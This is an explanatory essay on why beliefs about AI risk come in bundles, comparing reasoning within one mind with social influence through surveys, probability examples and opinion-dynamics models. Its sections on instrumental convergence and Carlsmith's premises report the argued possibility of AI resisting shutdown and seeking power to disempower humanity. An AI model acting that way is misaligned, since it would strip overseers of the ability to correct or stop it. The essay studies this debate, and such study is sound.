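# Why beliefs about AI risk come in bundles: reasoning within each mind or social influence

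## Two explanations for beliefs that go together, and how to tell them apart

Beliefs about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to come in sets. People who expect future AI systems to have goals of their own also tend to expect that nobody will be able simply to switch such systems off, to think a catastrophe likely, and to want development to slow down. People who doubt one of these four claims tend to doubt the others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found this pattern among 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, whose answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents rated the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" on a five-point scale of agreement. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon (AGI, which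 Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) gave it an average of 3.4, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

A *belief bundle* is a set of beliefs that the same people tend to hold together, whatever the cause. One explanation is *within-mind linkage*, in which a person holds the beliefs together because one gives them a logical or evidential reason to hold another, or because they want their beliefs to be consistent. The other is *social alignment*, in which the beliefs go together because people adopt the views of those they resemble or trust.

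Which explanation is right affects what we can learn from the disagreement. If within-mind linkage is right, people who share a bundle have each checked, to some degree, how its beliefs fit together. Changing a person's answer to one central question should then change several of their other answers. Such a question is a *crux*, one whose answer would change the person's view on a larger question. If social alignment is right, many people took their views from others, so the number who share a bundle is weak evidence that its beliefs are true, and refuting one belief may not change the others.

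### The camps and the communities

A *camp* is a group of people who hold the same bundle of beliefs about AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) give the usual labels in *Why They Disagree*. "Boomers" are techno-optimists who see AI as an extraordinary opportunity to improve human life. "Doomers" worry that it threatens humanity's existence. Advocates of "responsible development" think talk of extinction distracts from nearer risks such as lost jobs and misinformation. The camps differ most visibly in *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers the probability effectively zero.

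The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, holds nearly all the beliefs in the worried bundle. Its staff think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way. They call human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development, and MIRI's research leaders put its probability above 90 per cent without an aggressive near-term policy response.

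Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They expect its economic effects to take decades and reject scenarios of a sudden leap in capability. They say the phrase "AI is normal technology" is at once a description, a prediction and a prescription, and they offer this bundle of beliefs as a worldview.

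Research communities cut across these camps. The *AI safety community* focuses on controlling advanced AI, and the *AI ethics community* focuses on present harms such as bias and unfair treatment. People belong to these communities because of what they work on, so a safety researcher can have a low p(doom). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a persistent struggle between the two communities over attention, funding and policy. They also warn against oversimplifying either side, for example by assuming that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

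### How far the four beliefs support one another

Of the four beliefs in the worried bundle, those about goals and the off switch are the most closely connected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2012) instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. Staying in operation is an obvious candidate, since a system built to prove theorems and a system built to run a factory both fail at their task if someone turns them off. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI extend the point to control in general, arguing that an AI that favours plans with a high chance of success will favour plans in which other agents make few relevant decisions. The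 inference still depends on capability, because a weak system with goals of its own would be easy to switch off.

Getting from there to a likely catastrophe takes more argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supplies part of that argument. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable AI need not have benign goals. But a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists three questions that they leave open: how hard alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can accept all the claims about goals and off switches and still have a low p(doom).

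Whether to slow AI development is a policy question, so the answer depends on values and strategy as well as on beliefs about AI. Someone who expects catastrophe may oppose a slowdown for fear that less careful developers would take the lead, while someone who expects none may favour one to protect jobs. The belief that AI will have goals is relevant to the policy only because it affects how dangerous AI seems, and wanting a slowdown is no evidence about what goals AI will have.

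So careful reasoners' beliefs should correlate most strongly where one belief directly supports another, and more weakly where the support passes through other beliefs. If each neighbouring pair in the chain of four correlated at 0.6, and nothing else connected the beliefs, the belief about goals and the wish to slow down would correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. If all the beliefs in a bundle correlate strongly with each other, something else must also be connecting them.

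### Reasons, packages and copying

People in every camp can give reasons that connect their beliefs, but this does not show that the reasons came first. Koçak and colleagues reconstruct Yampolskiy's argument that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible because it would amount to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has done with any complex system. They add that the reasoning a speaker expresses may differ from the private reasoning that produced the opinion.

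In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) used the term "constraint" for how well one can predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. He distinguished logical, psychological and social sources of constraint, and judged the social sources the most important and the logical ones the least. On his account, a very small number of people combine ideas into an apparent whole, and everyone else receives them as a package, often learning which ideas go together without learning why. Coppock and Green (2022) still place the essay at the forefront of research on public opinion.

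Copying can produce bundles of beliefs even when nobody designed the bundle or passes it on whole. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review mathematical models of how opinions change as people interact. Two common ingredients are assimilation, in which a person's opinion moves toward the opinions they hear, and *homophily*, the tendency to have more contact with similar people. When people copy mostly within their own circle, each circle can drift toward its own mixture of opinions. Across the whole population, this creates *issue alignment*, a correlation between opinions on different issues. Schweighofer, Garcia and Schweitzer (2020), in *An agent-based model of multi-dimensional opinion dynamics and opinion alignment*, mention that people who favour legal cannabis are more likely to oppose nuclear energy, two positions with no obvious connection.

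### One correlation from two causes

A calculation shows why a survey of beliefs alone cannot decide between the two explanations. Suppose that in half of a population, each person has an 80% chance of holding belief X and, independently, an 80% chance of holding belief Y. In the other half, both chances are 20%. Within either half, knowing that someone holds X doesn't help predict whether they hold Y. Across the whole population it does, because 68% of people who hold X also hold Y, compared with 32% of people who don't hold X.

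In the whole population, half of people hold X and half hold Y. The share who hold both is ½(0.8 × 0.8) + ½(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34, but it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the two beliefs were independent across the population. The difference of 0.09 is their covariance. Each belief has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the correlation is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. A person picked at random from those who hold X has a 0.68 probability of also holding Y, compared with 0.32 for a person picked from those who reject X.

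The halves may be two social groups, each with its own prevailing opinions, in which case X and Y can be as unrelated as cannabis and reactors. Or they may be the people who accept and the people who reject one underlying hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis might be that advanced AI will have goals of its own, X that nobody can simply switch it off, and Y that catastrophe is likely. People who accept the hypothesis usually conclude X and Y, and people who reject it usually do not. Both explanations produce the same percentages, so the correlation cannot show which is true, even in a larger sample. Schweighofer and colleagues make the same point about simulations. A model can reproduce the right overall pattern even if its assumptions about individuals are wrong, because several mechanisms can lead to the same pattern.

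Both explanations may also be true at once. A person might take the underlying hypothesis from friends and infer X and Y from it on their own. Or members of a group might adopt X and Y together from the group and then find arguments that connect them. Converse described something similar to the second case, in which the shared interests of people in one social position bring certain ideas together and arguments connecting the ideas come later.

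### Four tests

Other kinds of evidence can distinguish the two explanations, or at least show how much each contributes. The explanations predict different answers to four questions.

| Test | If within-mind linkage is right | If social alignment is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a pair of beliefs correlate with the same sign in communities that have little contact? | Yes, because the same reasons connect the beliefs everywhere | Not reliably, because each community can settle on its own pairing |
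| 2. When one belief changes, do the others move? | Yes, those on which it bears | No, unless the person's loyalties change too |
| 3. Is the correlation confined to beliefs that bear on each other, and does it persist inside each group? | Yes to both | No to both: it reaches unrelated beliefs and fades inside each group |
| 4. Do positions follow personal ties when arguments and evidence are the same? | No | Yes |

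**Separate communities.** Converse gives an example of ideas that go together in one community but not in another. Visitors who knew the Amish expected any sect that had withdrawn from the world to shun new technology. The Shakers had also withdrawn, but they valued labour-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine. Converse took such variety as evidence that strict logic does not bind these ideas together.

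For AI, the safety and ethics communities are the natural pair to compare. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, using a language model as judge, classed 95.4 per cent of 3,555 papers from the two fields as disengaged from the tensions between them. But researchers who never write together may read the same books and newspapers, which can spread the same bundle of beliefs to both communities. Experimenters can keep groups more separate by sorting participants into "worlds" that cannot see one another's answers. A correlation between beliefs that is positive in one community and negative in the other also needs careful interpretation, since two communities can reason equally well from different background beliefs.

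**Changing one belief.** Converse defined constraint in a dynamic sense as well as a static one. The dynamic sense is the probability that a change in one belief would require, from the person's own point of view, some compensating change elsewhere. In the numerical example, an argument that persuades someone to reject the underlying hypothesis should lower the chances of X and of Y from 0.8 to 0.2 each. An argument against X alone might leave Y unchanged even if both rest on the hypothesis, so it matters which belief the argument targets, as well as whether it persuades anyone. Field gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings and one an ordinary news article, and saw shifts too small to establish any effect. Field therefore had little change in one belief from which to trace effects on the others.

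Outside the laboratory, opinions that change because someone has moved to a new social circle can look as if they were linked by reasoning. Someone who joins a new employer and revises five opinions within a year may have followed an argument from one to the next, or may have adopted their colleagues' opinions as a set.

*Against a General Factor of Doom* (Jeffrey Heninger, 2022) proposes asking people questions that all concern catastrophe but have no obvious connection, and checking whether the answers correlate anyway. Its list of nine questions about AI includes how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach a value system to an AI, and how hard it is to enforce good governance. Such correlations would not by themselves prove that people copy each other's beliefs, because they could also come from the general factor of doom that Heninger suspected, an overall pessimism within a single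 mind that affects every answer. People also disagree about which beliefs ought to correlate. Heninger reads Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as holding that early AGI makes a fast takeoff (a rapid climb from human-level to far greater ability) less likely, while others might expect the two to go together.

Field's survey asked whether respondents agreed that some AIs may be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. This question is a useful test because it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Of the respondents, 57 per cent agreed, and Field reports that the answers correlated minimally with the other beliefs, which favours linkage. However, the safety researchers, only about ten people, agreed a full point more strongly on average than the academics, which slightly weakens this evidence.

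For the other half of this test, an analyst has to define groups without looking at the beliefs, for example by employer, country or co-authorship. Sorting people by their answers would automatically remove most of the correlation. In the numerical example, the correlation inside each of two groups stays at 0.36 if acceptance of the hypothesis is equally common in both, and is zero if everyone in one group accepts it and everyone in the other rejects it. If 80 per cent accept it in one group and 20 per cent in the other, the correlation is still 0.36 in the pooled data but about 0.26 inside each group. One would expect an intermediate result like this if people reason from a hypothesis that their group has made more or less popular.

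**Personal ties.** Friends would tend to agree under either explanation, because people choose friends who think as they do. Starnini and colleagues describe models in which opinions and networks change together, with people dropping some contacts and forming others as their views shift. A fair test therefore needs ties that formed before the opinions or that an experimenter assigned. It also needs to hold the arguments constant, which is difficult when friends share arguments along with conclusions.

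Adopting beliefs through a social tie can be reasonable. A junior researcher who adopts a respected supervisor's p(doom) and view of regulation may be sensibly relying on the supervisor's judgement. But the researcher holds the two beliefs together because of that relationship, and might have adopted a different pair under a different supervisor.

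## How linked reasons within one mind produce a bundle

Someone who thought about AI alone could still end up with a bundle of beliefs. One belief may logically entail another, or two beliefs may rest on the same evidence although neither entails the other. A person may also make their beliefs agree more than the evidence warrants, because a mixed set feels inconsistent. These three kinds of link show up differently in what people say they believe.

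### Entailment

The prediction that AI will cause human extinction by 2070 entails that AI capable of doing so will exist by 2070. A person cannot coherently give a claim a higher probability than they give anything it entails. So anyone who gives such AI a 30 per cent chance of existing by 2070 must put the chance that it causes extinction by then at 30 per cent or less. But someone can coherently be certain that such AI is coming and still think extinction very unlikely.

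So even strict entailment can produce a modest correlation. Suppose 60 per cent of a group expect such AI by 2070, and 12 per cent expect it to cause extinction by then, all of them among the 60 per cent. The covariance is 0.12 − (0.6 × 0.12) = 0.048. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.49 and 0.325, gives a correlation of 0.30. The entailment is clearer from the combination of beliefs that nobody in the group holds, which is expecting AI to cause extinction without expecting the AI.

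### Two claims that rest on one hypothesis

Most links between beliefs about AI are looser than entailment. In the earlier numerical example, people either accepted or rejected the hypothesis that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own. Real people hold such a hypothesis with some degree of confidence, which we can call *q*. Let X again be the claim that nobody can simply switch such a system off, and Y the claim that catastrophe is likely. Suppose a person would give X a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis were true and 0.2 if it were false. Their credence in X is the average of the two, weighted by *q*:

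0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

Suppose the same numbers hold for Y. A person with *q* = 0.1 then gives each claim a probability of 0.26 and disagrees with both in a survey, while a person with *q* = 0.9 gives each 0.74 and agrees with both. This pattern doesn't require either person to copy anyone, or either claim to entail the other.

If people differ only in *q*, their credences in X and Y correlate perfectly. But people also know things that bear on only one of the claims, such as how engineers design shutdown mechanisms. Suppose *q* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives each credence a variance of 0.6² × 1/12 = 0.03. If this separate knowledge adds an independent variance of 0.01 to each credence (a standard deviation of ten percentage points), the correlation falls to 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75.

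The same model predicts how beliefs should change. Suppose a person with *q* = 0.5 becomes certain of X, perhaps because engineers tried to shut a system down and failed. By Bayes' rule their *q* rises to (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, which raises their credence in Y from 0.50 to 0.68. A good argument that engineers could build a reliable off switch even for an AI with its own goals would instead lower the 0.8 probability the person gives X if AI has such goals. It would leave *q* unchanged, so their credence in Y would change only if catastrophe depends directly on the off switch.

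In *The Rational Partisan*, the philosopher Brian Hedden defines two beliefs as unrelated if they are probabilistically independent given the evidence that bears directly on them, leaving aside evidence about who believes what. By this definition, X and Y are related for anyone unsure of the hypothesis but unrelated for someone certain of it, whose credence in Y should stay at 0.8 after learning that X is false. The people most convinced of the hypothesis should therefore be able to give up one belief in the bundle with little effect on the rest.

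### The pull of consistency

In this model, a person who is certain that AI will have its own goals still gives X and Y a probability of only 0.8 each. If their credence in both rises to 0.95 as they grow surer of the hypothesis, something other than the hypothesis is raising it. One possible cause is the halo effect, in which a good or bad opinion of a person or brand spreads to unrelated judgements about them. Another is mood affiliation, in which someone responds to how an argument affects the mood around an issue rather than to the argument itself. Heninger discusses both as related to the overall pessimism he suspects among people worried about AI.

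A wish for consistency can also help people reason, because noticing that two beliefs clash gives them a good reason to re-examine both. But it distorts their reasoning when the beliefs clash only in tone. "Catastrophe is likely" and "a good system of regulation would be easy to design" do not contradict each other, since governments may fail to adopt the system. Yet a person who sorts claims into worried and relaxed may feel unable to hold both. Surveys cannot easily separate this pressure from the effect of shared evidence, so laboratory experiments that change one belief at a time are important here.

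### Arguments with many premises

Links between beliefs also affect p(doom), because many people arrive at theirs through an argument with several steps. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act on their plans.
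2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigns each of the six premises a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of those probabilities.

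Someone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of six premises gets 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, for the conclusion. At 0.5 per premise the result is 1.6 per cent, and at 0.2 it is 0.006 per cent. A fourfold difference on each premise therefore produces a difference of about four thousandfold in the conclusion.

How often such extremes occur depends on whether people's answers to the premises correlate. Suppose that for each premise, half the population gives a probability of 0.8 and half gives 0.2. People might judge each premise separately, so that one answer doesn't help predict another, or a single attitude might determine all six answers.

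| | Premises judged separately | One attitude settles all six |
|---|---|---|
| People with p(doom) of 26% | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2 |
| People with p(doom) of 0.006% | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2 |
| Average p(doom) | 1.6% | 13% |

When people judge the premises separately, the most common result is three high answers and three low ones, which gives a p(doom) of 0.4 per cent. The average credence in every premise is 0.5 whether or not the answers line up, but the average p(doom) is eight times higher when they do. Two camps with very different p(doom)s may therefore disagree only moderately on each question, but always in the same direction.

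The estimate also depends on how the argument is divided into premises. Carlsmith, whose own estimate is above 10 per cent, warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises drives the total down. Three premises at 80 per cent each give a total of 51 per cent, and six give 26 per cent. He also treats his figures as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5 per cent but called that number "much too low".

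If an argument for doom needs six premises to be true, a p(doom) of 99 per cent requires an average credence of about 0.998 in them, which few people would defend. That figure is easier to reach with an argument in which any one failure is enough. Yampolskiy's argument about keeping software free of bugs for a century has this form. If control had a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred years would be 99.4 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be 9.5 per cent. These rates are illustrative, but they show how people who choose different forms of argument can end up far apart.

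### When good reasons pull beliefs apart

Good reasoning can also make two beliefs correlate negatively. According to Heninger, Christiano holds that short timelines (an early arrival of AGI) and fast takeoff are negatively correlated, because in a slow takeoff, AI systems short of AGI are already useful enough to speed up research, so AGI arrives sooner.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered Heninger on the forum LessWrong that timelines, takeoff and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated". He accepted Christiano's mechanism but thought another one was stronger, and he recalled from their conversations that Christiano thought so too. In this second mechanism, the harder AGI is to build, the later it arrives and the more gradually developers make the remaining progress, so long timelines go with slow takeoffs. Short timelines and fast takeoffs both raise p(doom) because they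 leave less time to prepare and to correct mistakes.

Both mechanisms can operate in one mind, and whether slow takeoff goes with short or long timelines then depends on what people disagree about. Suppose two forecasters agree on how hard AGI is, but one expects a sudden takeoff in 20 years and the other expects a gradual one in 15, because earlier systems will help with the research. Between these two, slow takeoff goes with short timelines. A third forecaster thinks AGI is much harder and expects a gradual takeoff in 35 years. Between the first and third, slow takeoff goes with long timelines. All three could be using the same model of how research speeds up, so opposite correlations in two communities would not show that either reasons badly.

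Other pairs of beliefs should hardly correlate. Richard Korzekwa, who also replied to Heninger, thought much pessimism rested on the view that people following current lines of research will by default fall into AGI with little warning. This view supports pessimism about timelines, takeoff, alignment and coordination. Korzekwa could not see why it should also support four other beliefs that he thought people tended to hold with it: that someone is extremely likely to pour resources into AGI despite serious efforts to prevent it, that narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) has no strategic importance, that warning shots (smaller accidents that reveal the danger) will change nobody's behaviour, and that computing costs will keep falling on trend. Kokotajlo agreed that these four should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and wanted someone to measure how strong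 the correlation actually is.

### Heninger's general factor of doom

Heninger's essay starts with a survey of climate experts by Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019). Experts who expected severe damage and had little faith in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering, deliberate intervention to cool the planet. This seemed backwards to Heninger, because he thought pessimists should be more open to another option. He guessed that the experts first decide how bad the outlook is and then answer every specific question to match.

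One reply on LessWrong offered a different explanation, that experts committed to cutting emissions may see geoengineering as a competitor because the better it works, the less urgent the cuts become. Another commenter objected that no single policy solves climate change, so the two approaches should complement each other. A third pointed out that the survey measured opposition, and someone can oppose a policy they expect to work. The climate result is therefore only weak evidence for a general factor.

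For AI, Heninger listed nine questions:

1. How soon will someone develop AGI?
2. How hard a takeoff will follow?
3. How fragile are good values, so that a slightly different ethical system would be much worse?
4. How difficult would it be to get an AI to learn a set of values?
5. How much work would it take to make an AGI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction?
6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
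7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good governance of AI research?
9. How hard is it to put such governance into practice and enforce it?

Heninger expected some pairs of questions to correlate for good reasons. Someone who groups them under "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", for example, might expect correlations within each group but not between them. Because the questions involve so many separate arguments, he thought correlation across all nine would suggest that people were relying on a general factor of doom instead of detailed models. He had only a "vague impression" that such a correlation exists among people working on alignment, and he did not find it in spot checks of a survey of machine learning researchers.

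The derivation from one hypothesis shows that this inference can fail. If *q* affects the answers to all nine questions, all nine will correlate, even if each person worked out every answer from a model of what AI is like. The commenter leogao defended his own beliefs this way, saying that most of the questions probe "a similar underlying model from a few different directions". He added that a community good at finding the truth should converge on most questions and be left with only a few cruxes. His nine answers were not all pessimistic, though. He expected corrigibility and enforcement to be hard, and put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if alignment went unsolved. But he did not expect teaching values to an AGI to be hard, and he thought designing a governance mechanism would be relatively easy, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it.

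To distinguish a shared hypothesis about AI from general pessimism, the size of the correlations matters more than whether they are all positive. With a single common cause, the correlation between two answers equals the product of each answer's correlation with the cause. Suppose the hypothesis about AI's goals correlates at 0.9 with the answer on corrigibility, 0.8 with the answer on teaching values and 0.3 with the answer on designing governance. The first two answers then correlate at 0.72, and each correlates with the third at 0.27 or less. A general pessimism that correlated at 0.7 with each answer would make every pair correlate at 0.49. Heninger also suggested checking whether pessimism in one field goes with pessimism in others, such as public health, which a gloomy temperament would explain but a hypothesis about AI would not. He wanted a survey of AI safety researchers, but Field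 reached only about ten of them.

In a footnote, Heninger proposed an exercise that bears more directly on his disagreement with leogao. It involves picking "doomy" or "not doomy" at random for each of the nine questions, then trying to write a plausible future that fits. If most of the 512 possible combinations make sense, it is odd that people settle on a few, but if most are incoherent, careful thought would produce a strong bundle. Heninger thinks real crises are mixed. During the pandemic, scientists designed a good vaccine faster than he expected, but public health agencies put politics ahead of probabilities more readily than he expected. A later LessWrong review of the essay concluded that a very weak general factor is plausible but that people rely on it too much.

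Philosophers have debated the same problem in party politics. Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* that clusters of opinion on unrelated issues are suspicious, because if one side is right about all of them, the other must somehow be wrong about all of them. A single error can explain many wrong answers only if the questions are linked. For example, an engineer who believes the Moon's gravity is 2.62 m/s², rather than the actual 1.62 m/s², will get every landing calculation wrong. Joshi sees no special problem with the clusters if one principle underlies all the disputed positions.

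He is cautious about how often one principle produces a bundle. Two people who both give priority to the worst off can still disagree about the minimum wage, because they disagree about whether it costs poor people their jobs. Similarly, someone convinced that AI will have its own goals still needs separate evidence about governments before concluding that regulation will fail. This supports a narrower version of Heninger's test, in which correlations between beliefs are suspicious only when a shared hypothesis has little bearing on those beliefs.

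Differences in knowledge can also make unrelated beliefs correlate, but only weakly. Suppose half the population answers each of two unrelated yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the other half guesses. The correlation between right answers is about 0.10, because guessers give a mix of answers instead of forming an opposing camp. To explain a second tight cluster, Hedden supposes that its members follow an opinion leader and adopt all of the leader's answers.

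## Models in which social influence aligns unrelated beliefs

Hedden's opinion leader gives followers a whole bundle of beliefs, but unrelated beliefs can also line up without a leader if people adopt views from others who already resemble them. Researchers study this process with agent-based models, computer simulations in which many *agents* (simulated people or groups) hold opinions and follow a rule for changing them. In an influential early model, published by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 1997, each agent stood for a village or other small community and had a list of cultural traits. Pairs of neighbours met at random, and the more traits they already shared, the more likely one was to adopt another trait from the other. Neighbours with no traits in common did not influence each other. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) quote Axelrod's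 conclusion that when traits correlate strongly within a region, nobody should assume "there is some natural way in which those particular traits go together".

### Two opinions among four people

You can work through a simplified version of Axelrod's rule by hand. Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev each have an opinion on whether AGI will arrive within ten years ("soon" or "late") and on whether journals should keep peer review ("keep" or "drop"). We assume that neither question bears on the other. Each person starts with a different combination, so the correlation between the two opinions is zero at first.

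Two people meet at random and talk. If they agree on only one of the two questions, a coin toss decides which one adopts the other's answer to the question they disagree on. If they agree on neither question, both keep their answers.

| | At the start | After Ben talks to Ann | After Cara talks to Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | soon, keep | soon, keep | soon, keep |
| Ben | soon, drop | soon, keep | soon, keep |
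| Cara | late, keep | late, keep | late, drop |
| Dev | late, drop | late, drop | late, drop |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |

Ann and Ben both expect AGI soon, and Ben adopts Ann's view of peer review. Cara and Dev both expect AGI late, and Cara adopts Dev's view of peer review. After these two conversations, beliefs about AGI timing and peer review are perfectly correlated among the four. Ann and Ben now share neither view with Cara and Dev, so no later conversation changes anyone's mind.

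With different coin tosses, Ann might have adopted Ben's view of peer review and Dev might have adopted Cara's. "Soon" would then go with "drop", and the correlation would be −1. Across all possible sequences of conversations, the four have a 60 per cent chance of splitting into two camps that disagree on both questions, and the two possible pairings of views are equally likely. In the other 40 per cent of cases, all four end up agreeing on both questions. A larger group must also end in one of these ways, because opinions keep changing until no two people agree on exactly one question.

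### Small affinities and the latte liberal

The combinations "soon, keep" and "late, drop" are matched here, and the other two are mixed. If two people agree on exactly one question, one of them has a matched combination and the other a mixed one. Each conversation that changes a mind therefore raises or lowers the number of matched people by one, and the coin makes both equally likely. So the chance that everyone ends up matched equals the share of people who were matched at the start. If that share was 55 per cent, and half the group held each opinion, the initial correlation was only 0.10. The group will still eventually reach one extreme, with a 55 per cent chance that everyone is matched and a 45 per cent chance that everyone is mixed.

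The odds are very different if there is a slight but lasting reason to favour one pairing, because its effect compounds as people copy each other. Suppose the person with the matched combination persuades the other in 55 per cent of these conversations instead of 50. If the group starts evenly divided, everyone ends up matched about 88 per cent of the time in a group of 20, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time in a group of 100.

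Daniel DellaPosta, Yongren Shi and Michael Macy studied this kind of amplification in *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (2015). They examined 22,572 pairwise correlations in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to see how closely political views correlate with tastes and lifestyles. In their simulations, small initial affinities between ideology and lifestyle grew into strong correlations because people associated with similar people and influenced one another. As Weatherall and O'Connor describe this account, a liberal's taste for lattes needs no deep ideological explanation.

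Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, objected that there is a simpler explanation. DellaPosta and his co-authors had no data on lattes, so Mutz and Rao used a 2014 national survey that asked roughly 1,050 coffee drinkers what they would order in a coffee shop. In that survey, 16 per cent of liberals and 9 per cent of conservatives chose lattes. This association is weak, with a correlation of about 0.11 if the two groups are equally large.

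Mutz and Rao then added possible explanations to their model one at a time. The number of Starbucks shops nearby, household income and gender all predicted who preferred lattes, but adding them left the coefficient for liberal ideology at 0.08. Adding nationalism, measured by agreement with three statements such as that American culture is superior to others, reduced it to 0.01. They concluded that conservatives avoid lattes because the name sounds foreign, and that liberals drink them because liberals are more at ease with globalization. If so, liberal ideology and a preference for lattes go together because of their content.

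The survey supports this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. Respondents rated their own country, not foreign-sounding products, and the figures on globalization came from other surveys. The model with nationalism included only 896 respondents, so part of the drop in the coefficient may come from excluding the other 163. People may also pick up their nationalism from the same circles that shape their politics and their taste in coffee. Adjusting for nationalism would then remove the correlation between politics and drinking lattes even if the foreign-sounding name had no effect.

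Still, the objection is a good reason to be careful about calling any two beliefs unrelated. Even the example of AGI and peer review is doubtful, because someone who expects AGI within ten years has a reason to resent waiting a year for a journal's decision. Mutz and Rao's finding is compatible with amplification, which can start from a link that slight, but it means the pairing can't be treated as an accident. It also complicates the test of separate communities. If every community pairs two beliefs in the same way, there may be a real link between them, but it could be much weaker than the correlation.

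### Topics that overlap

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, gave each agent a numerical opinion on every topic. A positive number means support, a negative number means opposition, and the size gives the strength of the conviction. With two topics, an agent's opinion *x* on the first changes as follows:

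rate of change of *x* = −*x* + *K* × Σ tanh[α(*x*′ + *c* × *y*′)]

The term −*x* makes an opinion fade towards neutral when nobody reinforces it. The sum Σ runs over the people the agent is in contact with at that moment, whose opinions on the two topics are *x*′ and *y*′. *K* is the strength of social influence. The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which caps the influence of a contact with extreme views. α is how controversial the topics are, and when it is high, even moderate contacts have a strong influence. The overlap *c* between the topics is 0 if they are unrelated and approaches 1 as they become the same topic. The opinion on the second topic follows the same equation with *x* and *y* exchanged.

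Influence adds up in this model, so two moderate supporters who talk both become firmer supporters. In the four-person example, people who agreed had no further influence on each other.

At each step, some of the 1,000 agents become active, and each active agent contacts ten others. The probability of contacting a particular agent is proportional to *d*^−β, where *d* is the distance between the two agents' opinions across all topics and β is the strength of homophily. Baumann and colleagues set β to 3, so an agent is eight times as likely to contact someone at half the distance. Opinions shift after each round of contacts, and the next round's contacts depend on the new distances.

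They found three outcomes:

- When α is low (0.05 in their example), opinions fade faster than contacts reinforce them, and everyone drifts to neutral on both topics.
- When α is high (3) and the topics do not overlap, each topic splits the population separately. All four combinations of support and opposition survive, and the correlation between the topics is 0.02.
- When α is high and *c* is about 0.71, the mixed combinations disappear. Agents either support both topics or oppose both, and the correlation is close to 1.

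When topics overlap, a contact who opposes one topic can push an agent to support it, because the contact's support for the other topic counts towards the first. Suppose a contact is mildly against the first topic (−0.2) and strongly in favour of the second (+1), with α at 3. Without overlap, the contact's influence on the agent's first opinion is tanh(3 × −0.2), or −0.54, which pushes the agent towards opposition. With *c* at 0.71, it is tanh(3 × (−0.2 + 0.71)), or +0.91, which pushes the agent towards support.

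Baumann and colleagues interpret overlap between two topics as a set of arguments that bear on both, so by their definition topics with any overlap are related. The model therefore includes a little of what reasoning within each mind relies on to link beliefs. Social influence accounts for the strength of the correlation, and the shared arguments account for its existence and direction.

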